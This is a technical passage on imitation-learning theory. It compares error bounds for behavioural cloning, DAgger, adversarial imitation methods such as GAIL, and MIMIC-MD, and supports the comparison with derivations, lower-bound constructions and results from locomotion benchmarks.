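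Wherever the two actions agree, the expression in the large brackets is zero. Where they disagree, it is at most $H-h+1$, the largest reward still available. Disagreement at step $h$ has probability $\varepsilon_h$, so

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)\ \le\ H\varepsilon_1+(H-1)\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_H\ \le\ H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h\ =\ H^2\varepsilon.$$

The gap can reach $H^2\varepsilon$ only if all the errors occur at the first step. If they are spread evenly over the episode, the middle expression is $H(H+1)\varepsilon/2$, about half as much. The gap cannot exceed $H$, so this bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/H$.

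One step of the derivation assumes the worst case, that the clone gets no more reward after an error. This is necessary because BC's data show how often the clone errs in the expert's states, but not how well it does afterwards.

*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (Syed and Schapire, 2010), published at about the same time, gives a similar analysis that also covers experts who sometimes vary their action in the same situation. It bounds the loss of a deterministic clone by $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,H^2$, so halving the bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. Some of this error may be harmless. If an optimal expert picks at random between two equally good actions, a clone that always takes the same one is wrong half the time but loses nothing. For near-optimal experts, Syed and Schapire also proved a bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$,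 but it has a factor of $H^3$ and an extra term for how far the expert falls short of optimal.

### What one slip costs

The size of the loss depends mostly on what happens after a mistake. Suppose that the expert earns one point at every step, and that the clone takes a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each step. If a slip forfeits that step's point and every later one, the clone earns its point at step $h$ only if it has not slipped yet, which has probability $0.999^h$. Its expected loss is

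$$H-\sum_{h=1}^{H}0.999^h.$$

The table compares this loss with the bound and with the losses from milder slips.

| Horizon | Bound $H^2\varepsilon$ | Slip ends all reward | Slip costs ten steps' reward | Slip costs one step's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | about 1 | 0.1 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 368 | about 10 | 1 |

Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the loss by 75 if a mistake is fatal, but the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon if a mistake wastes a fixed number of steps. Bagnell therefore suggests using an effective horizon in the bound, based on how long the consequences of a mistake can last, instead of the actual number of decisions.

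A fall on Hopper is close to the fatal case. In tests by Xu and colleagues, BC's gap grew 4.5-fold between horizons of 500 and 1000 steps, and 2.5-fold between 1000 and 2000. Fatal slips would produce roughly this pattern, with the loss growing like $H^2$ while most episodes finish without a slip, and like $H$ once most include one. But measurements at four horizons, each with a single demonstration, are too few to confirm the mechanism.

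Losses can also grow quadratically when the learner can recover from a slip. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem that Kääriäinen devised in 2006, in which the learner receives the correct previous output as input during training but its own during testing. The formula they give for the expected number of mistakes matches a process in which one slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip corrects the sequence. With an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 predictions and 284 in 1000.

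### Recoverability and the interactive expert

Some mistakes are easy to undo for someone who knows how. Recoverability, written μ, is the most total reward that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. In the notation above, and following Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*,

$$\mu=\max_{s,a,h}\Big(Q^{\pi^E}_h\big(s,\pi^E_h(s)\big)-Q^{\pi^E}_h(s,a)\Big).$$

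A small μ means recovery is easy. If a mistake ends all reward, μ equals $H$, and if it loses only one step's reward, μ is 1. Ross and colleagues note that μ stays small whenever the expert can return within a few steps to roughly the states it would otherwise have been in. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) treats programming by a language model as such a problem. The model writes a program, gets feedback and tries again. Because it could write a correct program at any turn, a bad attempt reduces the total reward by at most 1.

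However, a small μ does not protect BC. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) shows this with a simple example, restated here in terms of rewards. A good state gives one point per step and a bad state gives none. The expert's action in the bad state leads straight back to the good one, so μ is 1. But the expert never enters the bad state, so the demonstrations contain no example of the way back. Suppose a clone in the good state slips into the bad one with probability 0.001 per step, then stays there because it repeats its usual action. Over 1000 steps it loses about 368 points on average, the same as if recovery were impossible.

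DAgger fixes this particular problem because, after the first slip, the interactive expert shows the learner how to leave the bad state. Once it has learned this, the learner loses one point per slip, or about one point in 1000 steps.

The general guarantee comes from the performance difference lemma with the two policies' roles exchanged. If the hybrids follow the learner first and the expert afterwards, the same cancellation gives

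$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_h}\Big(Q^{\pi^E}_h\big(s,\pi^E_h(s)\big)-Q^{\pi^E}_h\big(s,\pi_h(s)\big)\Big).$$

Now the states are those the learner visits, and the expert takes every action after the one on which they disagree. By the definition of μ, each disagreement lowers the expected return by at most μ. If $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate in the states it visits, the imitation gap is at most $\mu H\varepsilon'$.

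This inequality holds for BC too, but BC training does not control $\varepsilon'$. In the two-state example, the clone's error rate is 0.001 in the states the expert visits and about 0.37 in the states the clone itself visits, because it is wrong at every step it spends in the bad state. DAgger trains directly on the states that determine $\varepsilon'$.

Those states change whenever the policy changes, so it isn't obvious that the training ever settles. Ross and colleagues solved this by treating each round as a step of an online learning problem. DAgger's training rule is "no-regret", meaning its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. In each round, DAgger evaluates the current policy on the states that policy has just visited. The policies' average error in their own states is therefore close to $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$, the error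 of the best single policy on all the states collected. At least one policy must do as well as the average. After on the order of $\mu H$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, one of the policies has an imitation gap of at most $\mu H\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ plus a constant.

The theorem assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not generally have. Also, $\varepsilon_{\text{best}}$ can be larger than BC's ε, because a single policy has to be right both in the expert's usual states and in those that the learner's mistakes lead to. This does not seem to have mattered in the car game. Bagnell reports that DAgger quickly reached almost no failures per lap with the same number of expert examples and the same kind of linear model as BC.

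Without an interactive expert, AIL cannot claim DAgger's guarantee, but it too trains the learner on the states the learner itself reaches.

### How many demonstrations BC needs

The bound so far takes the error rate as given. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how that rate depends on the number of demonstrations when the number of states, $|S|$, is finite.

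With a deterministic expert, tabular BC makes no errors in states that the demonstrations contain at the step in question. It can go wrong only in states missing from the data at that step. If the expert visits a state at step $h$ with probability $p$, all $N$ demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The state's expected contribution to the error rate is at most $p(1-p)^N$. A common state has a large $p$ but is almost certainly in the data, while a very rare state is probably missing but hardly matters. The worst case is a state with $p=1/(N+1)$, and even that contributes at most $4/(9N)$. Adding up the states gives an error rate of at most $4|S|/(9N)$, and Ross and Bagnell's bound turns this into an expected imitation gap of at most

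$$\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

If episodes are twice as long, this guarantee requires four times as many demonstrations to keep the loss below a fixed number of points, or twice as many to keep it below a fixed share of the total reward. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the bound on the loss grows by only a factor of $\log N$ if the expert may choose different actions in the same state. Combining Ross and Bagnell's approach with an estimate of the expert's action probabilities gives a much weaker guarantee, because the error in those estimates shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

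An upper bound alone does not prove that BC does badly. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which a policy with error rate ε has a loss of order $H^2\varepsilon$, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that BC would match the expert exactly on this problem after a single demonstration. The example therefore shows that a policy with a low error rate can have a large loss, but not that BC would ever learn such a policy.

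### A problem that defeats every offline method

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any method that learns from $N$ demonstrations alone, there is a problem on which the expected imitation gap is at least of order $|S|H^2/N$, or $H$ if that is smaller. In the worst case, BC is therefore as good as any offline method, up to a constant factor.

Their construction combines unrecoverable mistakes with states that are just rare enough to be missing from the data. One state is a dead end with no reward and no exit. Of the others, one is very common, and each of the remaining $|S|-2$ has probability $1/(N+1)$. Each episode starts in a state drawn from this distribution. The expert's action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a new state drawn from the same distribution, while any other action leads to the dead end. The construction picks the expert's action at random, separately for each state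 and each step of the episode.

A rare state is missing from all $N$ demonstrations at a given step with probability of about $1/e$, or 37%. When the learner meets such a state, nothing in its data bears on which action is right, and no method can do better than guess. With two actions, the learner guesses wrong half the time. The chance of a slip at each step is then about

$$\frac{|S|-2}{2e(N+1)}.$$

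With 12 states and 1840 demonstrations, this comes to 0.001. Because a slip ends all reward, the expected losses match the fatal case in the table, at 4.9 points out of 100 for the shorter episode and 368 out of 1000 for the longer one. The upper bound for the shorter episode is about 29 points, roughly six times the expected loss, although the loss scales the same way in both results. The expected losses are averages over experts whose actions are chosen at random, so for any given method, at least one expert must produce a loss at least as large as the average.

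An interactive expert does not help with this problem. Once the learner has slipped, it is stuck in the dead end, where the expert's answers are useless. It learns most from an episode by following the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. The lower bound therefore also applies to DAgger with $N$ episodes. Interaction does help when mistakes are easy to undo. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarises earlier results showing that DAgger's gap is then at most of order $\mu|S|H/N$, which matches BC's rate when $\mu$ equals $H$. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) adds that one version of DAgger needs no more data than BC even without any assumption about recovery.

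A learner that can practise for many more than $N$ episodes, however, could try both actions in a rare state and discover that one leads to a dead end that appears in no demonstration. The lower bound therefore does not rule out better performance by AIL, and some error bounds for AIL grow only linearly with the horizon.

### Separate policies for separate steps

Rajaraman and colleagues caution that their bounds describe the worst case, and that BC need not be the best choice on more structured problems. Structure can also favour BC, as it does in the standard locomotion tasks when demonstrations are complete. The lower-bound proof instead relies on unfamiliar states appearing at random throughout the episode.

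The growth in error also depends on the right action changing from step to step. With 1840 demonstrations of 100 steps each, every rare state appears about 100 times across the data. The learner lacks guidance only because knowing the right action for a state at step 17 doesn't help it predict the right action for that state at step 60. If the expert always took the same action in a given state, and the clone used one policy for all steps, the clone would almost certainly have seen the right action for every state, and its loss would be practically zero. Longer episodes would then help BC, because each demonstration would contain more examples.

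Most practical imitation learners are of this second kind. The network that controls Hopper uses the same parameters at every step, and Foster and colleagues observe that virtually all experimental work uses this kind of parameter sharing. They proved that the gap of BC with the log loss grows at most linearly with the horizon when the expert is deterministic and such a learner can represent it. The quadratic lower bound therefore cannot by itself explain why BC fell so far behind on Hopper.

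## Why might matching state-action distributions stop errors from compounding?

The quadratic bound limits how badly BC can do, but it doesn't show that AIL should do better. That takes a second argument. In AIL, drift shows up as a difference between the learner's and the expert's state-action distributions, which training can reduce. This leads to a bound on the imitation gap that grows only linearly with the horizon.

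### The linear bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they have no overlap. With rewards between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is at most the sum of these distances over the steps. If the learner's state-action distribution is within a distance ε of the expert's at every step, then

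$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(d^{\pi^E}_h,d^{\pi}_h\big)\ \le\ H\varepsilon.$$

BC's bound for an error rate of ε was $H^2\varepsilon$. To see where the other factor of $H$ has gone, start from an action error instead. Let δ be the probability, at each step, that a clone disagrees with a deterministic expert in a state the expert visits. Both policies start from the same states, so after one action their state-action distributions differ by at most δ. The environment then applies the same transitions to both, which cannot increase the distance. At step 2 the states therefore differ by at most δ, and new disagreements add at most another δ. By step $h$ the distance is at most $h\delta$, and the sum over the episode is

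$$\delta+2\delta+\dots+H\delta=\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\delta.$$

In the quadratic bound, one factor of $H$ comes from drift and the other from adding up the lost reward. The linear bound contains only the second, because ε already includes any drift. The policy can still drift, and AIL has to prevent this by making ε small.

### The result for GAIL

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, worked out this comparison for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. They measured BC's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\big(p(x)/q(x)\big)$, between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. Maximum likelihood minimises this quantity when data are unlimited. For GAIL they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two state-action distributions. If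 no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the imitation gaps are at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{GAIL}}}.$$

The square roots come from converting the divergences to total variation. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) obtained the same dependence on the horizon as a side result and concluded that GAIL has an advantage when its discriminator is well trained.

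A real discriminator is a neural network that can represent only some functions, so Xu, Li and Yu proved another bound that measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in average output that any of these functions can produce. The bound on the gap is still proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. It also grows with three errors: how badly the best available policy matches the recorded pairs, how badly those pairs represent the expert, and how far training stops short of the optimum. The theorem assumes that a weighted sum of discriminators can reproduce the true reward.

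With a small class of discriminators, a few recorded pairs are enough to estimate the distance, but the distance may not reflect differences that affect the reward. If the class contains only constant functions, every policy is at distance zero from the expert. In their experiments, a moderate penalty on the discriminator's gradients worked better than a large penalty or none.

They also measured how BC and GAIL perform at effective horizons $1/(1-\gamma)$ of 10, 100 and 1000. Each learner had three demonstrations of 1000 steps. The table gives its discounted return as a share of the expert's, averaged over three runs.

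| Task | BC, horizon 10 → 100 → 1000 | GAIL, horizon 10 → 100 → 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 38% → 27% → 13% | 18% → 49% → 81% |
| Hopper | 99% → 56% → 18% | 95% → 95% → 98% |
| Walker2d | 105% → 71% → 32% | 99% → 98% → 92% |

BC was ahead on all three tasks at the shortest horizon and far behind at the longest. This matches the direction the theory predicts but doesn't establish the exponents. Between horizons of 100 and 1000, BC's gap grew about 10-fold on HalfCheetah, 15-fold on Hopper and 21-fold on Walker2d, whereas quadratic growth would have been 100-fold. These results are consistent with a quadratic upper bound, but a linear law would fit HalfCheetah just as well. The listed BC settings also include no regularisation, and Li, Xu and colleagues later found that regularised BC does well with complete demonstrations.

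Xu, Li and Yu write that their result does not show that GAIL is better than BC overall, and they leave the difficulty of optimising the policy to later work.

### Matching rewards or matching values

The same reasoning extends beyond GAIL. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats imitation as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and a discriminator chooses the function $f(s,a)$ on which learner and expert differ most. The expected total of such a function is called a moment. When training stops, some difference ε per step remains. If the function that determines performance is among those the discriminator can choose, ε limits the imitation gap.

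The choice of $f$ depends on how one writes the performance gap between the expert and the learner. In reward matching, $f$ stands for the reward, and the discriminator compares its total over the learner's rollouts with its total over the demonstrations. The two forms of the performance difference lemma lead to the other games. Off-policy value matching compares actions in the expert's states, and $f$ stands for $Q^\pi$, the reward the learner would go on to collect. On-policy value matching compares actions in the learner's states, and $f$ stands for $Q^{\pi^E}$, which requires an interactive expert.

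| What the method matches | Own rollouts | Interactive expert | Examples | Upper bound on the gap | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | yes | no | GAIL | order $\varepsilon H$ | order $\varepsilon H$ |
| Off-policy values | no | no | BC, ValueDice | order $\varepsilon H^2$ | order $\varepsilon H^2$ |
| On-policy values | yes | yes | DAgger | order $\varepsilon\mu H$ | order $\varepsilon H$ |

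The off-policy bound has an extra factor of $H$ because a value can be as large as $H$, while a reward is at most 1 in size. The games scale all functions down to the same range, so a remaining difference of ε in the off-policy game can represent a loss of order $\varepsilon H$ at every step. With an interactive expert, the recoverability μ replaces one factor of $H$. Swamy and colleagues require recovery to be easy under the true reward and under every reward the discriminator might use.

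The lower bounds use a problem in which one wrong action sends the learner over a cliff, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Suppose the learner takes that action at the first step with probability $\varepsilon H$ and makes no other mistakes. The off-policy game counts only this one possible error in $H$ steps, so the average error is $\varepsilon$, yet the learner loses about $\varepsilon H \times H = \varepsilon H^2$. A reward-matching discriminator can also penalise every later step at the bottom of the cliff. If the average difference is $\varepsilon$, the learner can then fall with a probability of only about $\varepsilon$, and it loses about $\varepsilon H$.

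These bounds do not depend on the number of states, so they apply to continuous control, unlike the tabular results of Rajaraman and colleagues. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that training comes close to an equilibrium of the game. Like Ross and Bagnell's example, the lower bounds do not show that a method would learn such a bad policy from demonstrations.

Swamy and colleagues built a new method for each game. Their off-policy method, AdVIL, which trains adversarially on recordings alone, did about as well as BC and ValueDice on most tasks. An adversarial objective without rollouts therefore brought no clear advantage, as the classification predicts. AdRIL, which matches rewards and runs the policy in the simulator during training, learned HalfCheetah from far fewer demonstrations than BC needed.

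### Is it the expert's states that matter?

Two years earlier, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, had looked for the cause by experiment. They wrote each method as the minimisation of a divergence:

| Method | Quantity it minimises |
|---|---|
| BC | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E\,\Vert\,\pi)$, averaged over the expert's states |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\pi^E}$, minus an entropy term |
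| AIRL | $\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi}\,\Vert\,d^{\pi^E})$ |
| FAIRL | $\mathrm{KL}(d^{\pi^E}\,\Vert\,d^{\pi})$ |

AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) is a later method related to GAIL, and FAIRL is a variant of AIRL that Ghasemipour and colleagues created for the test. In this formulation, the adversarial methods differ from BC in two ways, either of which might explain why they perform better.

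One possible explanation is that adversarial methods match the expert's states as well as its actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues conjectured that matching states is especially useful because, in common tasks, the reward depends more on the state than on the action.

The other is the direction of the divergence. BC's forward KL heavily penalises a learner for rarely doing something the expert often does, so the learner tends to spread its probability over everything the expert might do. AIRL's reverse KL penalises behaviour the expert seldom shows, so the learner tends to concentrate on part of what the expert does. With little data, doing a few things well could be the better strategy. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) independently argued for the reverse KL in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, on the grounds that BC and GAIL often interpolate between different ways of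 doing a task when copying any one of them would be enough.

FAIRL separates these explanations, because it keeps BC's forward direction but applies it to the state-action distribution. The chain rule for KL shows what this adds:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi^E}(s,a)\,\Vert\,d^{\pi}(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi^E}(s)\,\Vert\,d^{\pi}(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^E}}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^E(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

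FAIRL minimises the forward KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's state-action distributions. This divergence is the sum of a term that compares their state distributions and BC's objective, which compares their actions in the expert's states. FAIRL and BC therefore use the same direction of the KL, so if direction were the main cause of AIL's lead, FAIRL should do about as badly as BC.

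It did not. The table shows average total rewards over three runs, with 4 and with 32 demonstrations, when each policy always takes its most likely action.

| Task | BC, 4 → 32 | AIRL, 4 → 32 | FAIRL, 4 → 32 | DAgger, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 → 872 | 8043 → 8347 | 7924 → 8302 | 8418 |
| Ant | 82 → 147 | 6024 → 5984 | 6607 → 6365 | 6978 |
| Walker | 1804 → 726 | 3979 → 4433 | 4297 → 4807 | 4874 |
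| Hopper | 1435 → 2253 | 3393 → 3425 | 3379 → 3428 | 3460 |

FAIRL scored about as well as AIRL, and both came close to DAgger. Ghasemipour and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that matching states contributes most.

The experiment rules out the direction of the KL as the main cause on these tasks. It is weaker evidence for state matching, because FAIRL also interacts with the simulator during training and BC does not. All the methods learned from every 20th pair, which particularly hurts BC, and BC's score on Walker fell when it had eight times as much data, which suggests a problem with its training. It may be impossible to separate state matching completely from interaction, since a learner that has no information about the dynamics cannot predict which states its actions lead to. The experiment also didn't test whether rewards depend more on states than on actions, but the linear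 bound doesn't need that assumption because it holds for any bounded reward on states and actions.

### Two different errors called ε

The value of ε differs between $H\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$, so comparing them does not show that AIL is $H$ times better. In *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, an earlier version of the analysis, Xu, Li and Yu (2019) note beside their own comparison that the two methods' errors measure different things.

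Xu, Li and Yu used an example in 2020 to show that BC's quadratic dependence is unavoidable. The same example shows how large the difference can be. The learner makes one choice at the start, then stays forever in either a good state worth 1 point per step or a bad state worth −1. The expert chooses the good state with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. With an effective horizon of 1000, the learner scores about 100 points less than the expert.

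The two policies differ only at the first step, which carries a thousandth of the total weight, so their average action error, in total variation, is 0.00005. Their state-action distributions differ by 0.05, because the effects of the first action last for the whole episode. Rewards range from −1 to 1, which doubles both bounds. For this policy, the quadratic bound is $2\times1000^2\times0.00005=100$ points and the linear bound is also $2\times1000\times0.05=100$ points.

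Reaching a distribution error of ε is therefore much harder for AIL than reaching an action error of ε is for behavioural cloning. Consider again a learner that slips with probability 0.001 per step and earns no reward after a slip. Over 1000 steps it loses 368 points, and its average distribution error is 0.368. To bring the distribution error down to 0.001, it would have to slip only about once in 500,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that when mistakes are unrecoverable, keeping the gap linear can require an action error that shrinks in proportion to $1/H$. They conclude that neither reward matching nor an interactive expert is a "silver bullet" here.

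They also point out that matching rewards can be a much harder optimisation problem than BC. Suppose there are two actions and 20 steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. BC has to choose between two actions in each of 20 recorded states, so it considers 40 options in total. A deterministic learner that matches rewards has to search among $2^{20}$, or about a million, whole trajectories, because each choice changes which states come later.

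AIL's objective weights a small error by its effect on the rest of the episode. If Hopper falls at step 100, BC's loss includes at most one slightly wrong torque, whereas AIL's comparison includes the 900 steps Hopper then spends on the ground. Training therefore strongly favours correcting the error, provided that the learner can discover how and that the demonstrations are good enough to show the expert's distribution.

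### Estimating the expert's distribution

The linear bound assumes a small distance from the expert's true distribution, but the learner has only $N$ demonstrations. Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that the linear results of 2020 and 2021 hold for unlimited expert data. They also describe the standard way to extend those results to finite data, which goes back to Abbeel and Ng, and to Syed and Schapire.

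Take TV-AIL, which picks the policy whose distribution is closest to the recorded frequencies $\hat d_h$. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates. TV-AIL's choice must therefore be at least as close to the recorded frequencies as the expert's true distribution is. Going from the expert to the record and from there to the learner covers at most twice the estimation error:

$$V(\pi^E)-V(\pi)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\hat d_h,\,d^{\pi^E}_h\big).$$

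It remains to ask how accurate the frequencies are. If the expert is in a state with probability $p$ at some step, the recorded frequency of that state has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{p/N}$. Over all $|S|$ states, the expected absolute errors add up to at most $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, with the worst case when all states are equally likely. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so the number of actions does not matter. Summing over the steps gives an expected imitation gap of at most

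$$H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}.$$

AIL's error bound still grows linearly with the horizon, but it now shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, while BC's bound of $\tfrac49|S|H^2/N$ shrinks as $1/N$. With 20 states and 1000 steps, AIL's bound becomes informative above 20 demonstrations and BC's above roughly 9000. Beyond about four million demonstrations, BC has the smaller bound.

Errors in the frequencies can make TV-AIL perform worse than BC. In an example from Xu and colleagues, there is a single step and two equally likely starting states, but by chance four of ten demonstrations start in the first state and six in the second. The learner cannot change where it starts. If it always copies the expert, it visits the first state too often by 0.1 and the second too rarely by 0.1, a total mismatch of 0.2. If it takes a wrong action in the first state 20% of the time, the total mismatch is still 0.2. TV-AIL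 may therefore settle on a policy that errs in a tenth of all episodes, while BC would be perfect. By repeating this kind of problem over $H$ separate steps, Xu and colleagues show that $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ is the correct order for TV-AIL in the worst case.

When $N$ is smaller than $|S|$, the bound exceeds $H$. No policy can lose more than $H$ points, so the bound then guarantees nothing, yet this is when AIL's lead is most striking. Hopper has a continuum of states, so the tabular bound does not apply to it.

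The theorem of Xu, Li and Yu replaces the number of states with the complexity of the discriminator class, but it doesn't help much with so little data. GAIL learned Hopper from about 200 recorded pairs. With that many pairs and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone is 1.6, in units of the largest possible discriminator output, and the distance can never exceed 2 in those units. The theorem also treats the recorded pairs as independent samples, but pairs from the same episode are closely related.

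In a problem constructed by Xu and colleagues, the standard analysis gives a bound far larger than the measured gap between the expert and the learner. The problem has 19 good states, all equally likely at each step as long as the learner copies the expert, and one bad state with no exit. A single demonstration contains only one state per step, so that state's estimated frequency is 1 instead of 1/19, and the estimate for the other 18 is 0. The absolute errors add up to about 1.89 per step. Over 1000 steps, this gives a bound of 1895 points, nearly twice the largest possible loss. TV-AIL's measured gap was 0.71. Doubling the horizon doubled the estimation error, but the gap stayed at 0.71.

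The bound is so loose here because it allows for possibilities that this problem rules out. It covers rewards that depend on which good state the learner is in, but here every good state gives the same reward. It also allows the learner to reproduce chance features of the single demonstration, but here the dynamics spread any learner that acts correctly over all 19 good states. The bound cannot be improved for tabular problems in general, so an explanation of success with one demonstration has to rely on features of the problem like these.

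## What does knowledge of the dynamics add to a fixed set of demonstrations?

Demonstrations show what the expert did, but only in the states the expert reached. Using rollouts, the learner can find out where an action leads in any state it can get to, but not what the expert would have done there. Knowing the transition function exactly is equivalent to having unlimited rollouts.

AIL uses the dynamics to work out the learner's own state-action distribution, but it estimates the expert's distribution from the recorded frequencies alone. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) point out in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that this estimate does not use the transition function.

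*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-state problem in which this lowers the learner's reward. With 100 demonstrations, nine episodes in ten start in state 1 and the rest in state 2. The expert's first action leads to either state with equal probability, and the state then stays the same for the rest of the episode. Each step earns one point in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The learner has a real choice only at the first step, if it starts in state 2, where another action is certain to keep it there. Over 1000 steps the expert earns about 500 points on average.

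Suppose that 55 of the 100 demonstrations end in state 2, which is an ordinary fluctuation. A learner that matches this frequency will take the wrong action whenever it starts in state 2, because this raises the share of its episodes that end there from 50% to exactly 55%, and it will lose about 50 points. BC has almost certainly seen the expert's action in both starting states, so it loses nothing. A learner that used both the demonstrations and the dynamics could calculate the 50% instead of counting, because it would know the expert's action in both states and where that action leads.

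### MIMIC-MD

In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues used this idea to build an algorithm, MIMIC-MD (MD stands for "minimum distance"). It assumes a finite number of states, a deterministic expert, and exact knowledge of the transition function and the starting distribution.

1. The learner splits the $N$ demonstrations at random into two halves. A state counts as covered at step $h$ if the first half contains it at that step.
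2. It clones the first half. From here on it considers only policies that copy the expert in every covered state, and leaves the actions in all other states open.
3. It calculates part of the expert's distribution. If a path has stayed in covered states up to step $h$, the learner knows every action the expert would have taken along it, so the probability of the path is a product of known transition probabilities.
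4. It estimates the rest from the second half, by counting the demonstrations that have entered an uncovered state by step $h$ and are at the pair $(s,a)$ at that step. The first half is no use for this because, by definition, it contains no uncovered states.
5. It adds the two parts together and picks, from the policies left after step 2, the one whose state-action distribution is closest to the total.

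The estimate for each pair is therefore

$$\tilde d_h(s,a)=\underbrace{\Pr\big((s,a)\text{ at step }h,\text{ covered path}\big)}_{\text{calculated}}+\underbrace{\widehat{\Pr}\big((s,a)\text{ at step }h,\text{ uncovered path}\big)}_{\text{counted in the second half}}.$$

All the policies left after step 2 agree on the calculated part, so the final choice depends only on the counted part. Making this choice originally meant minimising over polynomials of degree $H$, but Rajaraman, Han and colleagues later rewrote it as a convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

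In the dead-end problem, this is enough to steer the learner away from the wrong action in an uncovered state. No held-out demonstration reaches the dead end, so a learner that goes there assigns probability to a state the expert never visits.

### How the bound improves

The gain comes from having less to estimate. At each step, the expert is in an uncovered state with probability of order $|S|/N$, so by step $h$ it has met one with probability of at most order $|S|h/N$. Counting has to deal only with those episodes. If states with a total probability of $p$ have to be estimated from $N$ samples, the errors add up to at most about $\sqrt{|S|p/N}$. Putting in $p=|S|h/N$ gives

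$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}\cdot\frac{|S|h}{N}}=\frac{|S|\sqrt h}{N},$$

and the sum over all steps is of order $|S|H^{3/2}/N$, compared with $|S|H^2/N$ for BC. Since $p$ can never exceed 1, the argument also gives $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$, the bound for plain distribution matching. MIMIC-MD's gap is of the order of whichever is smaller.

The bounds on the loss for 20 states and 1000 steps, in points out of 1000, are as follows. They omit all constants, so only their rough proportions are meaningful.

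| Demonstrations | BC | Plain matching | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1000 | 447 | 447 |
| 10,000 | 1000 | 45 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 14 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.6 |

MIMIC-MD has a better bound than plain matching only when $N$ exceeds $|S|H$, here 20,000 demonstrations. Below that, a full-length episode may well reach a state the demonstrations don't cover, in which case the learner must again rely on counts. The result improves the worst case for large data sets, but it does little to explain why GAIL needed only a handful of demonstrations on Hopper.

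The benefit of knowing the dynamics also depends on the expert being deterministic. For a stochastic expert, the best bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved with known dynamics is $|S|H^2\log N/N$, which BC already achieves without knowing them.

### What no simulator can reveal

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, even when the dynamics are known exactly, every method has a gap of at least order $|S|H/N$ on some problem. In their construction, every action leaves the learner in its starting state, so knowing the dynamics doesn't help. Only the expert's action earns a reward. If the starting state is missing from the demonstrations, which happens with probability of order $|S|/N$, the learner has to guess at every step.

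This left a factor of $\sqrt H$ between the lower bound and what MIMIC-MD achieves. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues closed this gap by proving a lower bound of order $H^{3/2}/N$ for problems with as few as three states. Their simplest example has four states. The expert spends most of its time in a main state and enters a rare state with probability of about $1/N$ at each step. From there it goes either to a state that gives a reward of one per step or to one that gives no reward, and the choice depends on the step. A constant fraction of these choices never appear in the data. If each unseen choice is equally likely to go either way, the expert's probability of being in the rewarding state at step $h$ is uncertain by about $\sqrt h/N$, and this uncertainty adds up over the episode to $H^{3/2}/N$.

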